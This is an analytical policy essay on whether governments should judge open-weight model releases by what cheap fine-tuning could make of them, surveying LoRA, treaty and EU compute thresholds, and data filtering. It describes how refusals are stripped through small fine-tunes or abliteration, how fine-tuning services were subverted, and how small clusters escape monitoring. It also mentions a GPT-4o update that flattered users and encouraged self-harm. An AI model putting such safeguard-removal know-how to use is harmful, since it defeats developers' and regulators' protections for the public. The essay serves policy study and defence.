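# Regulating the release of AI model weights by what fine-tuning could make of them

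## What would it mean to regulate weights by their fine-tuned ceiling?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model over the internet. A developer can instead publish the weights, making the model "open-weight", so that anyone can download a copy, run it on their own hardware and alter it. Governments have considered limiting such releases, and they would need a test to decide which ones to limit. One proposal would judge the weights by the most dangerous model that someone could make from them with a stated amount of effort. The law would regulate publishing the weights, but not later changes to them.

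### Releases, fine-tuning and adapters

In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters (another word for weights), so that developers could change it as they wished (SiliconANGLE, *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones because most developers who publish weights hold back the training code and the data. People often call both kinds open source. The weights matter most to a regulator because they are what someone else needs to repurpose the model. Licence terms offer little control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which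 Meta's licence forbade.

Nobody can recall published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A hosting site can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it and pass it on. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese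 organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, describes release as one-directional: a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A developer that withholds a model by mistake can therefore correct the error after a delay, but one that releases a model by mistake cannot.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on far less data and with far less computation than the original training took. In its full form it changes every weight. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that someone trains and adds while the original weights stay as they were. The best-known kind comes from *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. Each layer of a model contains large tables of weights. Take one such table, W, with h rows and d columns. LoRA leaves W fixed and trains two narrow tables, U with h rows and r columns, and V with r rows and d columns, where r is a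 small number. The adapted layer then uses

W′ = W + UV

If h and d are both 4,096 and r is 8, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while U and V together hold 65,536, or 256 times fewer. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of trainable weights by up to 10,000 times and the memory needed for training by a factor of three. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) reports that combining LoRA with storing the frozen weights at lower numerical precision reduced the memory for fine-tuning 15-fold.

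By the end of 2023 people had made hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, according to *S-LoRA* (2023). The maker of an adapter can share it as a small separate file or merge it into the model. The merged weights W′ have the same shape as the original weights W, so the result looks like any other set of weights. Both the adapter and the merged model are derivatives, meaning models made by changing released weights or adding to them.

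### Three effects of an adaptation

An adaptation can remove a model's refusals. Developers train most models to decline dangerous requests, but this training leaves the underlying capability in place. Proud and Fram note in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) that an attacker with the weights can strip out refusals with a short fine-tuning run, or by deleting a single direction in the model's internal activity, a technique known as abliteration. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites earlier work by Lermen and colleagues, who used the fine-tuning method LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for under $200 of computation. Hugging Face now hosts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" variants of advanced models, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe*.

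An adaptation can also bring out a capability that the model already has but doesn't show in ordinary use. Researchers call this elicitation, and it can take very little fine-tuning. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked examples from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The same training produced small gains or losses in the versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Twenty-nine examples can hardly teach reasoning from nothing, so the larger model probably already had most of the ability.

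Or an adaptation can add something new, which usually costs more. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure the difference. Let ℓᵢ be the model's prediction error on training example i just before it trains on that example, and let L be the finished model's average error on fresh examples. Their quantity is the sum

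EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

When errors are measured in bits, the sum estimates how much usable information training added to the model. *Bits That Count* applies the same measure and finds that when a model already has a capability, a few bits from a single example can be enough to reach a large share of its best performance. A capability the model lacks has to come from the training data, which Donoway and colleagues consider a higher and more predictable barrier.

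Before fine-tuning, a model with a latent capability can get the same score as a model without it, which makes regulation difficult. Two models might both fail a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and one of them might pass it after an afternoon of fine-tuning. Testing the models as they stand would not reveal which one.

### The argument for regulating release

The case for the proposal runs as follows.

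1. Adapting released weights is cheap, and people can do it in private.
2. Governments therefore cannot enforce rules on fine-tuning or on adapters.
3. Releasing the weights is a single visible act by a party that the authorities can identify.
4. A rule meant to prevent dangerous derivatives should therefore attach to the release.
5. Other people will adapt the weights once they are public, so the test must be the best adaptation those people could make, and the score of the model as shipped is the wrong measure.

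Chan and colleagues made an early version of the first two points in 2023, when they warned that it would be hard to impose evaluation costs on scattered and possibly anonymous developers. The third holds for a company that announces a model on its website, but not for stolen weights, which a rule on release cannot cover. As for the fourth, a rule on release could take several forms. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, a chapter from the US telecommunications agency's 2024 report on open weights, lists bans on wide distribution, export controls, licensing for firms that receive weights, and mandatory staged release, in which access widens step by step.

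*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting distribution misses the real weakness, because fine-tuning also defeats the safeguards of closed models whose owners sell fine-tuning as a service. It cites an experiment in which ten adversarial examples were enough to defeat the safeguards on OpenAI's own service, for under $0.20. The point about fine-tuning is fair, but a company that hosts a model can watch for abuse and cut off the customer, which a developer can't do after publishing the weights.

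Step 5 has the widest support. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's pre-release study of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier safety tests of open-weight models for examining only the released version. Tse and colleagues write that developers must assess the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that a worst-case assessment has to cover malicious fine-tuning. But all three are about how to assess risk, and someone can accept their reasoning and still reject a legal limit on release.

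The step also depends on who does the adapting. Most people who download a model have neither the skill nor the wish to make it dangerous. Tse and colleagues explain that this offers limited protection, because a professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The relevant level of effort is therefore that of the most capable group likely to misuse the model or share a modified version.

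### A formal definition

Write θ for the released weights and a for an adaptation, which can be any change to those weights, including none. Let cost(a) be what the adaptation costs to make, and let S(a(θ), d) be the score of the adapted model on tests in a dangerous domain d, such as biological weapons or cyberattack. The fine-tuned capability ceiling for an adaptation budget B is then

C(θ, d, B) = the maximum of S(a(θ), d) over all adaptations a with cost(a) ≤ B

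The rule permits release if C(θ, d, B) stays below a threshold T(d) in every domain that it covers.

Proud and Fram use almost the same condition as a target for their research on removing capabilities. They require that the worst result, over all attacks within a budget and over ways of asking, stay at or below a threshold. In one of their experiments, two models refused all 159 geography test questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. When the researchers offered candidate answers one at a time and compared how strongly the models favoured "yes", the models picked the right answer about 91 percent of the time, provided it was among the candidates. Testing with only one question format can therefore underestimate the ceiling.

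Because leaving the model unchanged counts as an adaptation with zero cost, the ceiling is never below the score of the model as shipped. A larger budget can raise the ceiling but cannot lower it. Tamper resistance, the effort needed to undo a safeguard built into the weights, is counted in cost(a). Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If so, tamper resistance can keep an adaptation outside a given budget but not outside every budget.

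B also needs an upper limit. Proud and Fram observe that an attacker with enough computation could train a comparable model from scratch. With a budget that large, the ceiling would no longer depend on θ, and the rule would prohibit harmless releases along with dangerous ones. Wallace and colleagues chose a smaller budget. Their adversary has expert staff, good infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time, but could not build a model like gpt-oss on its own.

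Money is only a proxy for an adaptation budget, which also includes data, skill and time. Some actors have plenty of one but little of another. Tse and colleagues sort actors into four tiers that could serve as budgets. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and don't change any weights. Skilled developers have a single computing node and public LoRA software. Professional teams can carry out full fine-tuning, and well-resourced actors have data and computation comparable to a model developer's.

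### An example with invented scores

Suppose a regulator scores models from 0 to 100 in one dangerous domain and sets the threshold at 60. A developer wants to release a model, and testers find three scores. Assume that no other adaptation scores higher at these prices.

| Version of the model | Cost to make | Score | Decision if the rule used this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As shipped, refusing most questions | $0 | 5 | Permit |
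| Refusals removed | $200 | 45 | Permit |
| Refusals removed, then trained on the domain | $400,000 | 70 | Prohibit |

The ceiling depends on which of these versions the budget can pay for. It is 5 with B at $100, 45 at $10,000, and 70 at $1 million. The regulator would permit the release under either of the smaller budgets and prohibit it under the largest, although the weights are identical.

If the threshold were lowered to 40, a rule based on the shipped model would still permit release, but a ceiling rule would prohibit it for any budget of $200 or more. A regulator could get the same result by keeping the threshold at 60 and requiring a safety margin of 20 points between the measured ceiling and the threshold. A threshold therefore means little without a stated budget.

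The first row mostly records the model's refusals and gives little information about what it can do. For example, the released version of gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one of OpenAI's biology tests because it would not answer. The middle row measures what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Thinking Machines reports such a test in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It trained variants of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found that they remained comparable to existing open-weight models. This test gives less information about the third row, which is what a determined group could add through training in the domain. Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate that for gpt-oss.

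The 25-point gap between the second and third rows is the hardest to interpret. If the domain training taught the model something new, the gain may really cost about $400,000. If it brought out a latent capability, somebody may find a way to get the same gain for $4,000, and a release that the regulator permitted under a $10,000 budget would turn out to have been over the limit when it was released.

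### Where the argument can fail

The premise may be wrong, because governments can police adaptation better than the rule's supporters assume or because fine-tuning adds too little danger to justify the rule. The measurement may be unreliable, since the ceiling is the highest score that any adaptation could reach and testers can try only some adaptations. A fixed threshold may be the wrong kind of limit, because it leaves out marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already obtain. And states may not agree on a rule, in which case a developer in one country could publish weights that another country prohibits, and users everywhere could download them.

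## Can fine-tuning and adapters be policed directly?

The argument for regulating releases depends on the claim that governments cannot enforce rules on fine-tuning. Such rules are usually based on the amount of computation used, because a large training run needs many expensive chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. A small fine-tune is easier to hide because it needs little of either.

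### The cost of a small fine-tune

The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. A standard estimate of the computation in a training run is

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that it trains on. Each weight accounts for about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works backwards from the error to decide how to change the weights. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of 75 novels. The computation is

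6 × 70 billion × 10 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

This figure is too high for an adapter. Half of the backward work carries the error from layer to layer, and the other half computes a change for each weight. LoRA freezes the original weights and does not need those changes, so the factor drops from six to about four and the total to about 2.8 × 10¹⁸.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second when training at 8-bit precision and half its top speed, so it would finish the full calculation in about 70 minutes. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the computation would cost less than $4. Preparing the data and finding enough memory for a model of this size would cost extra, and the first attempt may fail, but the computation for even a hundred runs would cost under $400.

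### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains some of the strictest limits on training in any proposed treaty. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join. If any regime could police fine-tuning directly, it would probably be one like this.

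The definitions are broad. A "training run" is any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. The listed examples include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and training an adapter would almost certainly count. "Post-training" means any run after a model's initial training, as well as any further training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect. Every adaptation of today's public weights would therefore be post-training.

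Anyone may train below 10²² FLOP without approval or oversight. Above that, the developer must report the run in advance, hand over the code, give access to the data, and wait for approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. Post-training above 10²³ FLOP is banned, as is any training above 10²⁴. The example above uses about 1/2,400 of the compute needed to reach the 10²² threshold. Reaching it with the same model would require training on about 24 billion tokens instead of 10 million.

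Scher and colleagues explain why their treaty leaves so much fine-tuning unrestricted. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. They think it is infeasible to stop people from using those weights, but feasible to stop large modifications. They concede that small modifications can't feasibly be stopped once weights are public, which is the premise of the argument for regulating release, even with inspectors in data centres and a rule that only governments can authorise big runs.

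The treaty also regulates hardware. It measures a cluster of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. States must move any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility, where inspectors can use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared workloads to check what the chips are doing. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Smaller clusters may stay outside declared facilities, unmonitored, as long as their owners do not link them into larger ones or use them for prohibited training.

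The drafters picked 16 partly because a lower number would be harder to enforce. They think authorities could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

This means the treaty forbids some training that its monitoring would not detect. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, which they consider slow enough to make prohibited training impractical. But the limit for post-training is ten times lower, at 10²³ FLOP, and the owner of a lawful, unmonitored cluster of this size could break it in about 73 days. The authorities would have to learn of the breach from a whistleblower, a sales record or an intelligence service.

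Some adaptations may not count as training. Abliteration, which removes a model's refusals, only requires comparing how the model reacts to harmful and harmless requests, then making a simple edit to the weights. Merging can be as simple as averaging the weights of two existing models. Each method probably doesn't "optimize" parameters in the treaty's sense, and even if it did, it would not come near a FLOP limit.

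This treaty has a further problem as a model for controlling derivatives. Scher and colleagues wrote it to prevent superintelligence, and they observe that AIs trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless. That is true of models trained from scratch, but someone who fine-tunes gpt-oss-120b with the same 10²² FLOP starts from a model that OpenAI already trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty's separate limit on post-training partly accounts for this, but its monitoring threshold is the same for post-training as for training from scratch.

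Lowering the treaty's threshold enough to catch the 70-billion-parameter example would mean monitoring runs of around 10¹⁸ FLOP. One H100 can do that much computation in about 17 minutes. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a home computer would need between 50 minutes and three hours. Governments would therefore have to watch what people do on their own PCs, which Scher and colleagues reject as morally undesirable and possibly unworkable. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed threshold would allow more capable models each year. Better use of fine-tuning, they warn, is one kind of advance that could undermine the agreement with little warning. They propose restricting research on such methods, which is a much heavier intervention than a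 rule about releases.

### How lawmakers have treated modified models

Legislators had a different reason to think about fine-tuning. They needed to decide who answers for a model after somebody changes it.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it was made. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another's model also becomes a provider. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give an indicative test, under which the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission made the test relative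 because fine-tuning on the same data takes more computation for a larger model, and it did not want to treat large and small models differently.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the guidelines' threshold of one third of the original training compute. It presents the high threshold as a benefit because most developers can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. Developers who cross it need only document their own changes and the new training data. For gpt-oss-120b, the threshold would be about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 17 times the amount at which MIRI's treaty would ban a fine-tuning run. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

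The Commission designed this test to allocate obligations, not to catch dangerous adapters. Its treatment of changes below the threshold is more relevant here. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines state who is responsible for a modification too small to create a new provider, and infers that the original provider remains responsible. The Commission's reasoning supports this reading. Above the threshold, it holds the modifier of a systemic-risk model responsible because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how so large a change would affect the risk. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, which is close to the idea behind a fine-tuned ceiling.

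In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a 2025 study for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues knew of no technique that would let a provider calculate before release how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour. They doubted that one would arrive soon.

The same study considers testing the modified model and comparing its behaviour with the original's, instead of counting FLOP. One method scores both models on several broad capabilities and adds up the differences. Another compares their answers question by question. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first for deciding when a model has become a new one, because it ignores changes that affect only a few specific tasks. A regulator worried about weapons should prefer the second, because a fine-tune on one branch of virology might leave the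 broad scores almost unchanged, while a question-by-question comparison could concentrate on a dangerous domain. Either method requires somebody to test the derivative, so the authorities must first know that it exists.

California came closer to regulating releases by what fine-tuning could make of them when its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. According to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a fine-tuned version of a covered model became a covered model in its own right only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, it remained a "derivative" of the original.

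The bill required the original developer to take derivatives into account. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), describing the July 2024 version, explains that a developer could not make a covered model or a derivative available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. An earlier version went further and treated a model as having a "hazardous capability" even if the capability would appear only after fine-tuning, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. The bill therefore contained the main elements of a ceiling rule, including that it exempted small fine-tunes and held the original developer responsible for them. Because of the veto, no court or agency had to work out how to apply it.

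SB 53, the narrower law that California enacted in 2025, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and counts any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer towards it. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used or intends to use that much computing power on the model. Someone who trains an adapter for another company's model seems to fall well outside this definition.

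The table sets these thresholds against the 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of the example.

| Threshold | FLOP | Multiple of the example |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft: monitoring begins | 10²² | 2,400 |
| EU fallback, ordinary general-purpose model: modifier becomes a provider | 3.3 × 10²² | 7,900 |
| MIRI's draft: post-training banned | 10²³ | 24,000 |
| EU fallback, model with systemic risk: modifier becomes a provider | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 790,000 |
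| SB 1047: fine-tune becomes a covered model | 3 × 10²⁵ | 7.1 million |

A law can forbid a purpose instead of setting a limit on computation. In 2026 the EU prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the ban applies to anyone who puts a system on the market for that purpose or without reasonable safety measures, and to anyone who deploys one to make such images. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban applies regardless of the size of the training run, so it covers even a system built on a $4 fine-tune.

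Rules of this kind are worth having, and they let prosecutors bring charges. They work best where other people see evidence of the offence. Makers of such image generators tend to advertise them, and victims find the pictures. But a group that trains an adapter to help it design a pathogen has no reason to advertise, and there may be no victim to complain until the attack.

### Where supervision can work

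The premise is weakest for models whose weights are still private. A customer can fine-tune one of these only through the company that owns it, which receives the training data, can test the modified model before the customer uses it, and keeps the resulting weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the original provider has modified the model. A government could require these companies to screen the data and keep records. Screening can fail, as the ten-example attack on OpenAI's fine-tuning service showed, but the company can fix the flaw for every customer at once.

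That control does not extend to open weights, because a customer refused by one service can go to another or do the work alone. Many will rent chips by the hour from a cloud company, which ordinarily knows who is paying and how many chips they use but does not inspect the training data. SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to identify their customers, but according to Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, this duty applied only to sufficiently large customers. Someone who needs one chip for an afternoon would probably have been too small to qualify.

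Sites that share models can look for modified versions and remove them, but they can't remove an adapter that its maker never uploads. Adapters are also easy to share privately because they are small. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. An adapter with 256 times fewer numbers, as in the LoRA example earlier, takes up about half a gigabyte and fits on a memory stick.

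The size of the largest models is a more serious obstacle. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes 70 H100s, and training needs more memory for intermediate results. Few people own anywhere near that many. Compressing the weights to 4 bits reduces them to 1.4 terabytes, which takes 18 H100s, still slightly more than the 16 that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored.

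The barrier is memory, though, which FLOP limits do not measure. Even if Kimi K3 used all its parameters for every token, fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens would take about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one-sixtieth of the treaty's monitoring threshold. The treaty also defines clusters by computing speed. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them would stay within the limit and hold 2.26 terabytes, more than enough for the compressed weights. Few people own such hardware, but others can rent it. At $3 per chip-hour, 70 H100s cost $210 an hour.

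A larger model has fewer possible attackers, because it takes more hardware both to fine-tune and to run. This protection lasts only while no smaller model can do the job. It also depends on nobody with the necessary hardware publishing a modified version, since others could then skip the training and rent chips only to run it.

Long reinforcement-learning runs are easier to notice than ordinary fine-tuning because they use more computation. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts adds about two operations per weight for each token. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model makes two million attempts of 5,000 tokens each and then trains on all of them. This would take about 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, over a thousand times as much as the earlier example. MIRI's treaty begins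 monitoring at less than twice that amount, so a run with twice as many attempts would be monitored.

Such a run stands out on rented hardware because one customer occupies many chips for days or weeks. A cloud company could report it, and a law could require the company to ask what it was for. The same run would take a little over four days on 16 privately owned H100s at full training speed. In practice it would take longer because generating text uses the chips less efficiently, but the owner of an unmonitored cluster can keep it running for as long as they pay for the electricity.

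### Which adaptations escape

Converting the thresholds to money makes it fairly clear who could be policed. At $3 per chip-hour, 10²² FLOP costs about $8,400 and 10²³ about $84,000. The adversary that OpenAI imagined in its study of gpt-oss had a seven-figure computing budget. One million dollars would buy about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twelve times the limit at which MIRI's treaty would ban post-training. A government that monitored large clusters and required cloud companies to report long runs would have a good chance of noticing that adversary on rented chips, but almost no chance of noticing someone who spends $200 to remove a model's refusals or $4,000 to train it on a few billion tokens of specialist text.

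The same million dollars could instead buy 16 H100s, with half left over for staff and data. The group would train more slowly, but in 73 days it could do $84,000 worth of training unobserved. A patient, well-funded group therefore escapes oversight too, unless it needs far more than 10²³ FLOP or a model too large for its chips.

So governments can supervise fine-tuning of closed models through the companies that host them. They could also supervise very large training runs on open weights if they were willing to monitor data centres, although no law described above does this for modified models. They cannot reliably prevent private fine-tuning of open weights below roughly 10²³ FLOP, which includes nearly all adapters. Below that threshold, the second step of the release argument holds. The threshold also gives regulators a minimum adaptation budget, because a ceiling test that assumes less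 than 10²³ FLOP of fine-tuning would leave out adaptations that nobody can stop after release.

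## How much can fine-tuning add, and can a developer limit it?

A fine-tuning run that is too small for a government to notice may also be too small to matter. An attacker's gain from fine-tuning depends mainly on what the model learned before release. When a developer has only suppressed a capability, testers have usually restored it cheaply, sometimes with fewer than a hundred examples. Adding a capability that the model never learned costs more, mainly because good training data can cost far more than computation.

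### Restoring what a developer suppressed

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much capability a model's refusals hide. It multiplies the share of openly dangerous biology questions that the model agrees to answer by the model's accuracy on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of harmless facts close to dangerous ones. The "safety gap" is how much this product rises when someone removes the safeguards.

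Fine-tuning on 51 examples was enough to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3 models. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5 percent of dangerous questions, and the modified ones answered up to 95 percent. Accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed. With or without safeguards, it ranged from about 55 percent for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85 percent for the 405-billion-parameter one.

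If both these models answer 5 percent of the dangerous questions as shipped and 95 percent after modification, the smaller model's product rises from 0.03 to 0.52 and the larger model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The gap widens with size because larger models know more, while refusals keep the product near zero before modification. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models.

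The absolute scores overstate the danger. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so a model that knew no biology and answered 95 percent of requests by guessing would score 0.24. A correct multiple-choice answer also doesn't prove that the model can give usable instructions. The finding covers only two families of models, both with ordinary refusal training.

The attacker's fine-tuning also made the models worse at answering harmless trivia questions. An AI judge rated their answers 10 to 30 percentage points below the original models' answers, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Abliteration left the quality of the answers almost unchanged.

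Ordinary safety tests vary the prompt and leave the weights alone. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che and colleagues also changed the weights and the model's internal activity. They could undo leading methods for removing knowledge within 16 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights. They also found that the success of such tampering gave a cautious estimate of what new prompts could extract. Tse and colleagues cite this work to warn that tests of prompts and answers give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and they add that tampering tests give a tighter upper bound. Their claim about the upper bound is reasonable for prompt-based attacks, but a better fine-tune could always beat the ones the testers tried.

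### Teaching what the model lacks

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposes measuring an improvement made after training by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase the original training computation to get the same result without the improvement. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 50 on a test, and fine-tuning raises the score to 60. If a similar model would need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of original training to reach 60 without fine-tuning, the gain is 5.

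Most of the improvements in the survey had a gain above 5 on the relevant benchmark, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent as much compute as the original training. For the model in the example, 1 percent is 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft treaty.

The survey is old for this field, and many of its improvements came from better prompts or tools rather than changes to the weights. The unit also doesn't distinguish skills that fine-tuning brought out from skills that it taught, although the two would cost an attacker very different amounts.

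In later work on reasoning, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions. Its score on the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 8 to 15, and to 17 when they also made it reason for longer. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $21 at $3 per chip-hour. As with the 29 examples from DeepSeek R1, the fine-tuning probably brought out an ability that the model already had. Nobody had suppressed this ability, but bringing it out cost about as little as bringing out a suppressed one.

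Reinforcement learning might teach more, since the model learns from its own graded attempts without needing an expert to write out the answers. Researchers disagree about how much it adds. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford hold that a model gets its capabilities from pretraining, the original training on a huge body of text, and that later training only elicits them. They cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, who let models try each problem many times. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both had enough attempts. But in *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer, and it solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt.

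This dispute matters less to regulators than to researchers. If a model completes a dangerous task once in a hundred attempts, most attackers can't use it until they can tell which attempt worked. Training that makes the model succeed reliably therefore adds danger even if it teaches the model nothing new. But reinforcement learning needs a way to grade each attempt. A computer can check whether an attack on a program succeeded, while checking a step in growing a pathogen takes a laboratory, so reinforcement learning can probably improve a model more at cyberattacks than at biology.

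Factual knowledge is different, because a model cannot learn the result of an experiment through practice alone if its training data never covered that experiment. The best evidence on how much it takes to teach a model such facts comes from models that researchers deliberately trained without them.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering removes text on a dangerous subject before pretraining, so the model never learns from it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at Anthropic that filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a test of harmful capabilities, taken before any attack on the model, filtering cut the model's margin over random guessing by a third, and the model kept its useful abilities. If guessing scored 25 percent and the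 unfiltered model 55, for example, the filtered model would score 45.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the attack on several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers related to biological threats. This removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. A more precise version of the filter, in which a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents, used less than 1 percent as much computation as the training run.

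Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the WMDP biology questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities such as common sense and reading comprehension, but they warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

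The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, whereas earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps, often sooner. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, another safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on harmful topics.

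The attack took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. That price would deter nobody, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more. They think the data is more likely to be an obstacle. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and that material is harmless by design. Dangerous data would probably be harder to obtain. They estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help, but they also say that nobody knows how much data would be enough or how good it would have to be.

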